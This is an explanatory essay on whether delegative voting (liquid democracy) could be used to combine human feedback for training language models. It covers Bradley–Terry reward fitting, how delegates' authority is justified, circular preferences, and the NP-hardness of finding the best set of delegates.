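# Delegative voting as a way to aggregate human feedback for AI training

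## Human feedback, delegated votes and how they would fit together

In delegative voting, or liquid democracy, each person can vote on a question directly or pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. Political parties and online communities have used it to settle their own affairs. It is also one possible way to combine human feedback for AI training. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge the models' outputs and train the models on those judgements. These people disagree, and some know more than others about a given subject, but the developer has to combine their judgements into one training signal.

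### From comparisons to a reward model

Most developers use these judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. A language model produces several outputs for each of a set of prompts. Annotators, the people who judge outputs, look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Each pick is called a comparison. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network, that gives each output a numerical score, so that the outputs people preferred tend to score higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

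A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the comparisons to the scores. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. In training, the developer knows the comparisons and has to find the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard objective, which is to choose the reward model that minimises the following sum.

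Sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output))))

A comparison adds little to the sum if the preferred output scores far above the rejected one, and a great deal if the rejected output scores higher.

No term in the sum depends on who made the comparison. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and seven prefer A. The best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85, at which the formula gives 70 per cent. The gap is the same whether seven people are certain of A and three are certain of B, or all ten waver and happen to split seven to three. Because the sum runs over labels, each label has equal weight, and an annotator with 1,000 comparisons has twenty times the weight of one with 50.

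Pooling the labels in this way is already a voting rule, although developers rarely describe it as one. Conitzer and colleagues call it "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", and *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) says typical training proceeds as if it averaged individual feedback. Halpern and colleagues identify the rule as Borda count, provided that each output can take any score and the developer has unlimited comparisons. The fitted reward model then ranks outputs by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an output wins against a randomly drawn rival. Borda scores favour outputs that few people dislike. Suppose five annotators judge three outputs, with every pair compared equally often. Three annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Output A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival.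 Output B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so the reward model ranks B first although a majority likes A best. Some developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which would put A first in this example.

The last training step can magnify differences between the scores that aggregation produces. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the output's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. With the seven-to-three split above and a model that started out equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 70 per cent of the time at β = 1. At β = 5 the odds of A over B are (7/3)^5, about 69 to 1, so users would almost never see B even though three in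 ten annotators preferred it.

### Who votes, and with what weight

Delegation would change whose judgements are counted and how much weight each one has. In *Pirates in Wonderland*, Noel, Suzuki and Vetta (2021) represent a delegative vote as a delegation graph, a diagram with one point for each person and at most one arrow leaving each point. The arrow leads back to the same person if they vote and to someone else if they delegate. A person who abstains has no arrow.

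| Annotator | Choice | Final delegate | Weight of the vote cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | votes | Ada | 3 |
| Bo | delegates to Ada | Ada | – |
| Chen | delegates to Bo | Ada | – |
| Dara | delegates to Emil | none | – |
| Emil | delegates to Dara | none | – |

Delegation is transitive, so Chen's vote passes through Bo to Ada. Ada casts the vote at the end of the chain and is the final delegate, or "guru" in many papers, of all three. Ada's weight is 3, the number of people whose votes Ada casts, including Ada's own. Dara and Emil form a delegation cycle, a loop in which nobody votes, so their two votes are lost. If Emil decides to vote, the cycle breaks and Emil has weight 2.

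If Ada then prefers output A and Emil prefers B, A wins by three to two. After seeing the two outputs, Chen can still vote for B, which cuts Ada's weight to two and makes B the winner. The most important rule in *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, is that a direct vote overrides a delegation without any need to revoke it. The basic components listed in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) also let people delegate topic by topic, change their delegates and recall a delegation immediately. Recall would have less effect in AI training than in an assembly, because once the developer has fitted the reward model, an annotator who withdraws a delegation affects only the next round.

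*Modeling Liquid Democracy*, by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, traces how the parts of this scheme developed over more than a century. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed that candidates for parliament could use the votes they received, hand them to other candidates or leave them unused. Only candidates could transfer votes, and the votes moved only one step. In 1967 Gordon Tullock suggested that citizens themselves might either vote or delegate, and expected electronic communication to make this practical. James Miller added delegations that people could revoke and could limit to particular issues in 1969, and Bryan Ford defined transitive delegation in 2002. The German Pirate Party then applied the idea using a software platform, LiquidFeedback. According to *Liquid Democracy*, an annotated reading list by Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin,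 a study of the platform's largest installation covered about 14,000 users, 6,500 proposals and tens of thousands of delegations over four years. The list adds that liquid democracy is used in practice mostly for low-stakes decisions in mid-sized groups. A pool of annotators may well be mid-sized, but its decisions may not be low-stakes, because they shape a model that a great many people use.

### Two ideas that the theory needs

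Results about delegation lean on NP-hardness, a notion from computer science, and on Nash equilibrium, a notion from game theory.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves all large cases of such a problem quickly. One example is finding the smallest group of annotators such that everyone outside the group trusts someone in it. Checking whether a proposed group meets this trust condition is quick, but 50 annotators can form about a quadrillion groups. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so particular instances may be easy, and a fast method may still find a good answer when it can't guarantee the best one.

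A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose Ada and Bo both find judging tedious, and each gets a benefit of 0.5 from judging personally, 1 if the other judges and 0 if nobody does. It is an equilibrium for Ada to judge and Bo to delegate to her. Judging would reduce Bo's benefit from 1 to 0.5, and delegating back to Bo would reduce Ada's from 0.5 to 0, because the delegations would form a cycle and nobody would judge. It is also an equilibrium for Bo to judge and Ada to delegate. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it isn't necessarily fair and its total benefit isn't necessarily large.

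### Where delegation could enter training

An annotator could delegate as little as a single comparison. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about a drug's side effects might pass the question to a colleague, whose choice would then have weight 2 in the Bradley–Terry sum. The sum would otherwise be unchanged, and the reward model would still rank outputs by Borda score, now calculated from the weighted counts. The weighting can change the result. If one of the three annotators who ranked A first in the earlier example delegates to one of the two who ranked B first, B beats A by three to two, and the majority method switches to B as well.

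Brill and Talmon studied delegation at this level for ordinary elections in 2018. In their model, as Grossi and colleagues describe it, a voter can delegate different pairwise comparisons to different people, but the combined answers may be inconsistent. For example, one delegate may prefer A to B, another B to C, and the voter C to A. In an election this is an invalid ranking, which the organisers have to repair. A Bradley–Terry model could be fitted to the three labels without any repair, and on their own they would make the three scores equal. The damage would be less visible than in an election, so a developer might never notice the inconsistency.

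Annotators could instead delegate a whole class of prompts. An annotator might judge everyday questions personally, send medical prompts to a former nurse and name a general delegate for everything else. LiquidFeedback already supports a default delegate with exceptions like these, although Grossi and colleagues note that theorists have hardly examined such arrangements. Annotators then don't have to make a decision on every item. But whoever sorts the prompts into classes gains power, since a question about abortion could plausibly go to the medical, legal or ethics delegate.

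People could also vote at an earlier stage than the comparisons, on written rules. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model uses it to judge outputs in place of many of the human comparisons. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. Delegation fits most naturally here because everybody faces the same short ballot, as members of a party do. There are thousands of comparisons, however, and a typical one reaches only a few annotators, so most people would have no vote on it to delegate unless the developer changed how it assigns the work.

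Conitzer and colleagues propose delegating feedback in a single sentence of a paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In a section on who should provide feedback, they consider what a developer should do when it cannot consult all the stakeholders, meaning everyone an AI system will affect. They suggest drawing a representative sample or letting stakeholders elect representatives. Citing work by Paulin from 2020, they add that stakeholders "might also delegate their feedback rights to others", who may delegate in turn. The section gives no rule for weighting delegates' feedback or resolving cycles of delegation, and no account of how a delegated right would turn into training data.

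The sentence implies something broader than hired annotators passing difficult items to one another. If the public has the right to give feedback, people choose the annotators by delegating to them, and each annotator's weight reflects how many people they represent. If only hired annotators take part, delegation redistributes influence within a group the developer has already picked, and even a perfect delegation rule would give no influence to people outside that group.

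### Whether anyone has tried it

The surveys most likely to report a training run on delegated human feedback do not report one. Halpern and colleagues review how alignment research uses voting theory, including Borda scores, lotteries over outputs and separate reward models for separate groups, and do not mention delegation. Bachmann and colleagues go through AI development stage by stage, from the decision to build a system to its behaviour in use. They suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators could represent the public on technical choices, but not through votes that individuals delegate and can take back. Grossi and colleagues have collected 38 papers on models of delegative voting, and the machine-learning work they also cite concerns groups of classifiers, where the voters are programs that sort data into categories. One such paper, *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning*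 (Armstrong and Larson, 2024), uses delegation between classifiers to shrink the group during training, and reports less computation and better accuracy than with the full group.

The closest work with language models also involves no human voters. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had a small model answer each question 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight, which served as the voters. A group kept most of its voting weight if its eight answers agreed, and passed most of it to groups with similar written reasoning if they diverged. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions this scored 42.2 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for a plain majority vote. The whole gain came from adjusting how much weight each group passed on. When the researchers also steered weight towards groups that looked more reliable, the results did not improve, and in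 11 of 25 configurations they got worse. To their knowledge, nobody had applied delegation to repeated samples from a language model before. The experiment is some evidence that delegation can beat a majority vote where a correct answer exists, but it involved no training, and it used text similarity in place of one person's trust in another. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses people delegating their votes to AI agents instead.

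Evidence on how annotators would delegate is missing too. Grossi and colleagues report a severe lack of data on real delegations in any setting, and the few existing studies differ too much to compare easily. Any assessment of the proposal therefore has to start from theory developed for other electorates. Noel and colleagues measure an outcome by its total welfare, the sum of how well each person's final delegate serves them, and allow people to leave their choices partly to chance. They prove that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which total welfare is at least half of the maximum possible and each person expects at least half of what they would get from their best change of choice.

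More precisely, when each annotator either judges or delegates, what share of the largest possible total welfare can a delegation rule guarantee, and how much could an annotator still gain by choosing differently? Do those guarantees hold for real annotators, who make mistakes, may act strategically, and differ in skill and in how many people share their views?

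## What a delegated judgement stands for

Guaranteeing a share of total welfare is useful if delegates are meant to serve the people who chose them, but on some questions they have a different job, such as getting a fact right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgement can play in training, and finds that developers often mix them up. The role determines whether an annotator may delegate a judgement, and to whom.

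### Three accounts of annotation

On the first account, extension, annotators answer as they think the system's designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Delegation here is a form of subcontracting, in which an annotator who is unsure what the designers want passes the item to a colleague who knows them better. Since only agreement with the designers matters, the designers should decide who may receive such items, and they could just as well send the items to that colleague themselves.

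On the second account, annotators' judgements give designers evidence for what to believe. On a factual question, an annotator who knows less than a colleague has good reason to defer. The right delegates are people with the relevant knowledge, and a developer may reasonably accept only delegates who have shown it. But if ten annotators delegate a question to one pharmacist, the developer has one piece of evidence with a weight of ten, and a reward model will be trained on it as if it were ten separate opinions.

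Coyne also counts reports of a community's attitudes as evidence, for example on whether a joke is offensive. Delegation can distort these reports. Suppose three annotators in a representative group of ten find the joke offensive, and two of the three delegate to a colleague who doesn't. The measured share falls from 30 to 10 per cent, although nobody's reaction has changed. For the same reason, pollsters don't let respondents answer for one another. Delegation is easier to defend if annotators are asked what most people would think and the delegate is a better judge of the community's attitudes.

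On the third account, annotators have authority. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority. The authority comes from belonging to a random or representative group, a kind of "mini-legislature", and from the designers' consent to be bound by that group.

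On this account, delegation has its ordinary political meaning, but it is hard to reconcile with random selection. If 100 randomly chosen annotators pass their votes to six articulate colleagues, the group that judges is no longer representative. Its weighted votes may still be representative if each annotator picked someone who judges as they would. Delegation also lets annotators choose their representatives, which a random pool does not. Anyone in the represented population should therefore be eligible as a delegate. The designers' own staff should not be, since Coyne regards a mixture of authority and extension as "flatly inconsistent". On Coyne's view, annotators can't act independently of the designers and also answer to them.

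### Serving people and being right

Grossi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in research on delegative voting, between epistemic models, in which voters try to find a truth, and preferential models, in which voters have preferences over outcomes or over each other. "The best delegates" means something different in each kind of model.

In the preferential model of Noel and colleagues, the best delegates are those who maximise total welfare,

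W = sum over all annotators i of u_ij, where j is i's final delegate.

The utility u_ij runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well delegate j serves annotator i. In epistemic models, the best delegates maximise accuracy, the probability that the delegates who are right hold more than half of the total weight. Welfare depends on what each annotator thinks of each possible delegate, while accuracy depends on whether the delegates are right, so only accuracy needs a correct answer. Welfare also doesn't depend on which output wins, so an annotator whose delegate votes exactly as they would have is well served even if the other side has more votes. Finding the best set of delegates is computationally hard in general on either measure.

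Accuracy is the natural measure when delegated judgements serve as evidence about facts. Welfare is a closer fit for the authority account. Accuracy is also the measure when the judgements are meant to extend the designers' own opinions, but those opinions then count as the correct answers.

In a hypothetical case, five annotators are given two comparisons. In the first, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the two outputs differ only in the number. In the second, a user in early pregnancy asks about abortion. Both outputs contain the same facts, but one has a clinical tone and the other opens with sympathy for how hard the decision is. Ada, Bo and Chen would like to delegate. Dara is a pharmacist, and Emil shares the first three annotators' outlook on most moral questions.

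Dara is right about the dose 95 per cent of the time, the other four are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are all independent. On the tone, Ada, Bo and Chen each have a utility of 0.9 if Emil judges for them, 0.3 if Dara does and 0.5 if they judge in a hurry themselves. Dara and Emil always judge for themselves and each have a utility of 1.

| Delegate of Ada, Bo and Chen | Accuracy on the dose | Total welfare on the tone |
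|---|---|---|
| Dara | 95% | 2.9 |
| Emil | 60% | 4.7 |
| None, all five judge | 80% | 3.5 |

Dara is the best delegate for the dose and Emil for the tone. If the three annotators chose Emil for both because they feel close to him, the group would do worse on the dose than if nobody had delegated. Nobody can calculate accuracy for the tone unless the developer declares one output correct, and the best delegate would then be whoever agrees most with the developer.

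The second comparison doesn't clearly belong to one account. Coyne puts style under extension, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, but treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as evidence about a community's preferences. Coyne puts political controversies under authority. A sympathetic opening may imply that abortion is a grave moral decision, which some users would dispute, so the choice of tone partly takes a side, and that is a good reason to treat it as a question of authority. A company could still call it house style, which would leave the public no say in it.

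The two measures can diverge even when annotators care only about the truth. Suppose four annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and a fifth is right 75 per cent of the time, again with independent errors, and each person's utility equals their final delegate's chance of being right. If all four delegate to the fifth, total welfare rises from 3.55 to 3.75, because the four now have a more accurate delegate. But the accuracy of the group's decision falls from 85 to 75 per cent, because the other four no longer cast independent votes that could outweigh the fifth's mistakes.

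### Delegating one comparison at a time

A single output can include a dose and also have a tone, so an annotator who delegates the whole comparison to Dara gives her the moral question as well as the medical one. Coyne generally advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining answers. Annotators could divide their delegations in the same way, with Dara judging the facts and Emil the tone. The developer would still have to decide how much each dimension counts, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of whose judgement should settle it.

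Delegating in smaller units also takes more attention. In *Liquid Representation*, a master's thesis on the legitimacy of liquid democracy, Voorbergen (2024) points out that the Dutch parliament voted on 4,545 motions in 2019, almost ninety a week. Few citizens would want to choose a delegate for each one. Annotators would face a similar problem if they delegated each comparison separately, since nine outputs for one prompt make 36 pairs.

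Brill and Talmon's pairwise liquid democracy lets a voter delegate the comparison of each pair of options separately. Suppose Chen has to compare three answers about abortion, A, B and C. A and B seem to differ mainly on medicine, B and C on the law, and C and A in tone, so Chen picks a different delegate for each pair.

| Pair | Chen's delegate | The delegate's own ranking | Label recorded for Chen |
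|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Dara, the pharmacist | A, B, C | A |
| B or C | Farid, a lawyer | B, C, A | B |
| C or A | Emil | C, A, B | C |

Chen's labels now put A above B, B above C and C above A, even though all three delegates have consistent rankings and none of them has made a mistake. This circular ranking is not a delegation cycle, because each of Chen's votes reached a judge. Chen delegated to judges who used different criteria, and according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), circular preferences arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

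Theoretical work often excludes such annotators by assumption. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Under the theorem, no voting rule without a dictator can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. The argument assumes that each annotator has a complete and consistent ranking, which Chen no longer has.

Groups can produce circles without delegation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of three people with consistent preferences whose pooled judgements form a circle, with each pair splitting two to one. Dara, Farid and Emil would produce the same pattern if each judged all three pairs. Chen's delegations keep the circle but lose the dissenting votes, so three split verdicts become three unopposed labels. Circles are probably common. *Statistical Impossibility and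 Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions and with at least three annotators, the probability of a circle in the majority's preferences approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows.

### What a reward model does with a circle

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the gap between their scores. Going round the three outputs, the gaps must cancel:

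(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

An exact fit is therefore possible only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains, but developers fit the model whether or not they do. Chen's labels call for three positive gaps. If x, y and z are the gaps, fitting the model to these labels alone means minimising

log(1 + e^(−x)) + log(1 + e^(−y)) + log(1 + e^(−z)), with x + y + z = 0.

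The minimum is at x = y = z = 0, because widening one gap by reducing the others adds more to the total than it removes. Circular labels on their own therefore produce equal scores. Reversing all three of Chen's labels would give the same scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes the underlying property, which is that the model gives a circle and its reverse equal probability, whatever the scores.

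Circular labels can also distort what the model learns from everyone else. Suppose 15 annotators judge all three pairs. Ten prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C and twelve prefer A to C. The model fits these numbers exactly, with a gap of 0.69 between A and B and a 67 per cent chance that an annotator prefers A to B. Now add five annotators with Chen's circular labels. All five chose A over B, so the share of labels favouring A over B rises to 75 per cent, but the fitted probability falls to 62 per cent. It falls because the five also chose C over A, and fitting the model spreads that contradiction over all three gaps.

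*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a small language model to test how well reward models predict circular preferences. The researchers built four sets of these preferences from an existing collection of rated answers. In one set, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50 and 63 per cent of the choices correctly. The paper compares this to random guessing, which slightly understates the result, since any fixed ranking of three outputs gets at most two of the three pairs in a circle right. The researchers' own model predicted every choice correctly. It gives each output several numbers instead of one score, so it can represent circular preferences.

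A method that can represent a circle still needs a rule for choosing the AI model's output. Such methods usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mix of outputs that no other mix beats more than half the time. For Chen's circle, that mix gives each answer a third of the time. Equal Bradley–Terry scores lead to the same result if the model started out equally likely to give any of the three, so the more complicated method has no advantage on an isolated circle.

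Developers can also clean the data first. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for circles that contradict a trusted reward model, then corrects the labels or reduces their weight. This is reasonable if the labels are evidence and some are probably wrong. But if the delegates have authority, the developer is overruling people the annotators chose, so it would be better to show Chen the circle and ask for one delegate for all three pairs.

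Coyne's separate dimensions would prevent the circle. Dara would score all three answers on medicine, Farid on law and Emil on tone, and the developer would combine the scores in a weighted sum. Each answer would then have a single score, so the ranking would always be consistent, though it could include ties. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) treats this consistency as a limitation of reward models, because people's real preferences may be circular. But Chen's circle came only from the way the work was divided, so removing it would lose nothing of value.

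### Whether authority over values can be handed on

A pharmacist can answer a question about doses on someone else's behalf, but it is less clear that anyone can make a moral judgement for another person. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic argument against it in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, he writes that "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will". He argues that a people can want what its ruler wants today, because it knows what that is, but can't commit itself to wanting whatever the ruler will want tomorrow. In *Deputies or Representatives*, he concludes that deputies are merely stewards and that a law is void unless the people have ratified it in person.

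Rousseau was writing about the general will of a whole people, so his argument doesn't carry over exactly to one annotator's vote. But an annotator who delegates their vote on all future prompts about abortion makes the kind of promise he thought absurd, by agreeing in advance with someone else's opinions about outputs that don't exist yet.

Rousseau did allow representatives to carry out the law. By analogy, people could vote directly on the principles in an AI model's constitution and let delegates apply them. But principles for language models tend to be broad. A delegate deciding whether an answer about abortion is "respectful" has to make many of the moral judgements that the vote on the principle was supposed to settle.

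The main reply to Rousseau is that a delegator can take the vote back. Voorbergen argues that instant recall keeps voters from ever being truly alienated from their voting rights, and borrows a comparison of the delegate to an employee the voter can dismiss at any time. Rousseau offers some support for this, since he accepts that a ruler's commands can pass for the general will as long as the people are free to oppose them and do not. Likewise, if Chen could overrule Emil at any moment and doesn't, Emil's choices can count as Chen's.

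Chen's silence means little, however, if Chen doesn't know what Emil has chosen. Emil might judge hundreds of outputs a week, and withdrawing the delegation helps only until the developer fits the reward model. A developer who relies on this reply should show delegators their delegates' choices and leave time to override them before training begins.

Openness can expose annotators to pressure at work. Roumeas and Mikhaylovskaya, in *Liquid Democracy and the Problem of Authority*, name hierarchical pressure as one threat to the legitimacy of delegation, along with strategic delegation and unequal voting power. Annotators may not feel free to refuse to delegate to a team leader who can see their choice. Voorbergen suggests a partly open ballot, in which only the people who delegated to someone can see how that person voted. The developer would also have to keep managers from seeing who delegated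 to whom.

Long chains weaken the reply further, because Chen can hardly monitor a stranger Emil has passed the vote to. Voorbergen notes that in most electoral democracies a voter can appoint a proxy, but the proxy can't pass the vote on without the voter's consent. That would be a sensible rule for value judgements. A chain is easier to justify on factual questions, because a friend who follows medicine may know a better expert than Chen does.

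*Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer*, in The Liquid Democracy Journal, includes a question about a stricter arrangement without the advance promise, in which participants publish recommendations and each voter actively copies the ones they accept. Every vote would then be the voter's own act, which meets Rousseau's objection, but annotators would again have to attend to every comparison and would save much less work.

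*Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* defends a model in which delegates follow their own convictions and are indifferent to sanctions. In this model, delegators keep control mainly by choosing someone whose convictions they share, and they can use recall to correct a poor choice rather than as a threat.

None of this helps people who use the AI model but were never in the pool, because they have no delegation to withdraw. The annotators' authority over them still depends on how the developer selected the pool. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents decisions as the public's or the experts' while keeping much of the control. A developer could be accused of this if it let annotators delegate freely, removed the delegates it disagreed with and called the result democratic.

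## Why the best set of delegates is hard to find

If delegates are meant to serve the people who chose them, a developer would want to know how well the best pattern of delegation could serve everybody. Noel and colleagues measure their welfare guarantees against this best case. They prove that it is NP-hard to compute, even for a planner, such as the developer, who knows exactly what each annotator thinks of every possible delegate and can tell each annotator what to do.

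### The liquid democracy game

Noel and colleagues model the problem as a game with n players, here the annotators. Each annotator can judge, delegate to one of the n − 1 others, or abstain, which makes n + 1 options. As before, annotator i's utility is u_ij, a number from 0 to 1, if the final delegate is j, and 0 if the delegations lead to a cycle or to someone who abstains.

The number u_ii is i's utility from judging personally. It can be lower than i's utility from a trusted delegate, because judging takes time and knowledge. If it were never lower, no one would gain by delegating.

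OPT is the largest total welfare that any set of choices can produce. Annotators may also choose at random, but this can't raise OPT. The expected welfare is then an average over fixed patterns of delegation, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

Trying every pattern is feasible only for tiny groups. Fifty annotators with 51 options each can form about 10^85 patterns.

### Why the best pattern needs no chains

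A planner can ignore most of those patterns, because there is always an optimal one that consists of stars. A star is one annotator who judges and any number of others, possibly none, who delegate directly to that person. The proof rearranges any optimal pattern into stars without lowering total welfare.

Suppose some annotators have no final delegate because their delegations lead to a cycle or to someone who abstains. Their utility is 0. The planner can have the abstainer, or any one member of the cycle, judge instead. Everyone whose delegations led there then has a final delegate, and nobody's utility falls, since utilities are never negative. The planner can repeat this until every annotator has a final delegate.

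In an earlier example, Chen's vote reached Ada through Bo. If Chen delegates directly to Ada instead, Chen and anyone who delegates to Chen keep the same final delegate. Shortening every chain this way leaves only stars and doesn't change total welfare. Finally, any delegator with utility 0 can judge instead at no loss, so every remaining delegator has positive utility.

Choosing delegates therefore comes down to choosing a group D of judges. Once the planner has chosen D, everyone outside it should delegate to whichever member serves them best:

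W(D) is the sum of u_jj over the judges j in D, plus the sum, over everyone else i, of the largest u_ij with j in D.

For 50 annotators, this reduces 10^85 patterns to about a quadrillion groups. The problem is still difficult because nobody can both judge for others and delegate, so the planner has to decide which annotators are more useful as judges. The reduction also shows that chains and cycles don't cause the difficulty.

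*Algorithmic and Game-Theoretic Aspects of Computational Social Choice* (Papasotiropoulos, 2024) proves the same fact for voters who only approve or disapprove of each possible delegate, and calls the model "single-step" for that reason. Chains of delegation still matter when annotators choose for themselves, because they may not know who will judge in the end.

### An example with six annotators

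Suppose Ada and Chen trust Bo. Bo, Dara and Farid trust Emil, and Emil trusts nobody. Each annotator has utility 1 if someone they trust judges for them and 0 otherwise. Judging personally also has utility 0, on the assumption that the effort cancels out the benefit.

| Who judges | Ada | Bo | Chen | Dara | Emil | Farid | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and Emil | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
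| Emil only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bo only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is for Bo and Emil to judge. Total welfare can't reach 5. Emil's utility is always 0, so the other five would all need a judge they trust. Bo would have to delegate to Emil, which would leave Ada and Chen without a judge they trust.

If Bo delegates to Emil, Bo gains 1, but Ada and Chen lose 1 each because their votes now pass through Bo to Emil, whom neither of them trusts. Noel and colleagues trace low welfare in their game to this mismatch, where a chain of delegations can pass a vote to someone the original voter doesn't trust.

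### The proof of NP-hardness

A group of annotators is a dominating set if everyone outside it trusts someone in it. Finding the smallest dominating set is the NP-hard problem described earlier. The yes-or-no version is to decide, given a list of who trusts whom and a number k, whether a dominating set of at most k people exists. Noel and colleagues show that a fast way to compute OPT would also give a fast way to decide this.

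The list becomes a game if u_ij is 1 when i trusts j and 0 otherwise, and every u_ii is 0, as in the six-annotator example. A dominating set of at most k people then exists exactly when some pattern of delegation has total welfare of at least n − k.

If a dominating set has at most k people, its members can judge and everyone else can delegate to a member they trust. At least n − k people then have utility 1.

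For the other direction, suppose some pattern has total welfare of at least n − k. Every utility is 0 or 1, so the set S of people with utility 0 has at most k members. Anyone outside S trusts their final delegate. That delegate judges personally, which is worth 0, and so belongs to S. Everyone outside S therefore trusts someone in S, so S is a dominating set of at most k people.

Anyone who could compute OPT could answer the question about dominating sets by checking whether OPT is at least n − k. For the six annotators, OPT is 4, so the smallest dominating set has 6 − 4 = 2 members, Bo and Emil.

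All the games in this proof have all-or-nothing trust and no benefit from judging. Some other games are easy to solve. If every annotator likes judging at least as much as delegating to anyone else, everyone should judge. If one person is everybody's favourite delegate and is happiest judging, that person should judge for everyone. The hard games have popular delegates who would themselves be better off delegating. Papasotiropoulos shows that the problem is NP-hard even when each voter approves at most two others, but can be solved exactly and quickly when each approves at most one.

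### How close a fast method can come

Because the problem is NP-hard, no fast method can find the exact optimum in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast solution. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. A developer might accept 95 per cent of OPT, however, and the hardness of the exact problem doesn't determine whether a fast method could guarantee that much.

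Research on a special case does settle the question. In this case, trust is mutual, so u_ij = u_ji, and judging personally is worth 0. If a line joins each pair of annotators and is weighted by their shared utility, choosing delegates means covering the network with separate stars whose lines have the largest possible total weight. This is the edge-weighted spanning star forest problem, which biologists have used to align genetic sequences. Because it is a special case of the delegation problem, any limit on what fast methods can guarantee for it also applies to delegation.

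*Improved Approximation Algorithms for the Spanning Star Forest Problem* (Chen, Engelberg and colleagues) proves that no fast method can guarantee more than 19/20 (95 per cent) of the optimum unless P = NP. *On the Approximability of Budgeted Allocations and Improved Lower Bounds* (Chakrabarty and Goel) lowers this limit to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Their proof starts from m equations, each with three unknowns that can be 0 or 1. An equation states whether its three unknowns add up to an even or an odd number. Johan Håstad had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of equations that can nearly all hold together from sets in which scarcely more than half can. Chakrabarty and Goel turn the equations into a network, which in terms of annotators looks like this:

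- Each unknown has two annotators, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Their utility for each other is half the number of equations in which the unknown appears. This is high enough that exactly one of the two should judge, and that choice fixes the unknown's value.
- Each equation has four annotators, one for each combination of values that satisfies it. Each of them has a mutual utility of 1 with the three annotators who stand for the values in that combination.

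Dividing all the utilities by the largest brings them back between 0 and 1. If the chosen values satisfy an equation, all four of its annotators can delegate to a judge who matches them, but if the values violate it, exactly one of the four can't. The pairs of annotators for the unknowns contribute 1.5m in total, since m equations with three unknowns each contain 3m appearances. OPT is therefore about 4m + 1.5m = 5.5m if nearly all the equations can hold, and about 3.5m + 1.5m = 5m if only half can. A fast method that always found more than 5/5.5 = 10/11 of OPT would distinguish the two cases.

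*Weighted Upper Edge Cover* (Khoshkhah, Khosravian Ghadikolaei and colleagues, 2018) states that the best guarantee then known for the edge-weighted problem was one half, which is well below the limit of 10/11. Fast methods do better on simpler versions of the problem, which also have higher theoretical limits. *On Variants of the Spanning Star Forest Problem* (He and Liang, 2011) gives the limit for the simplest version.

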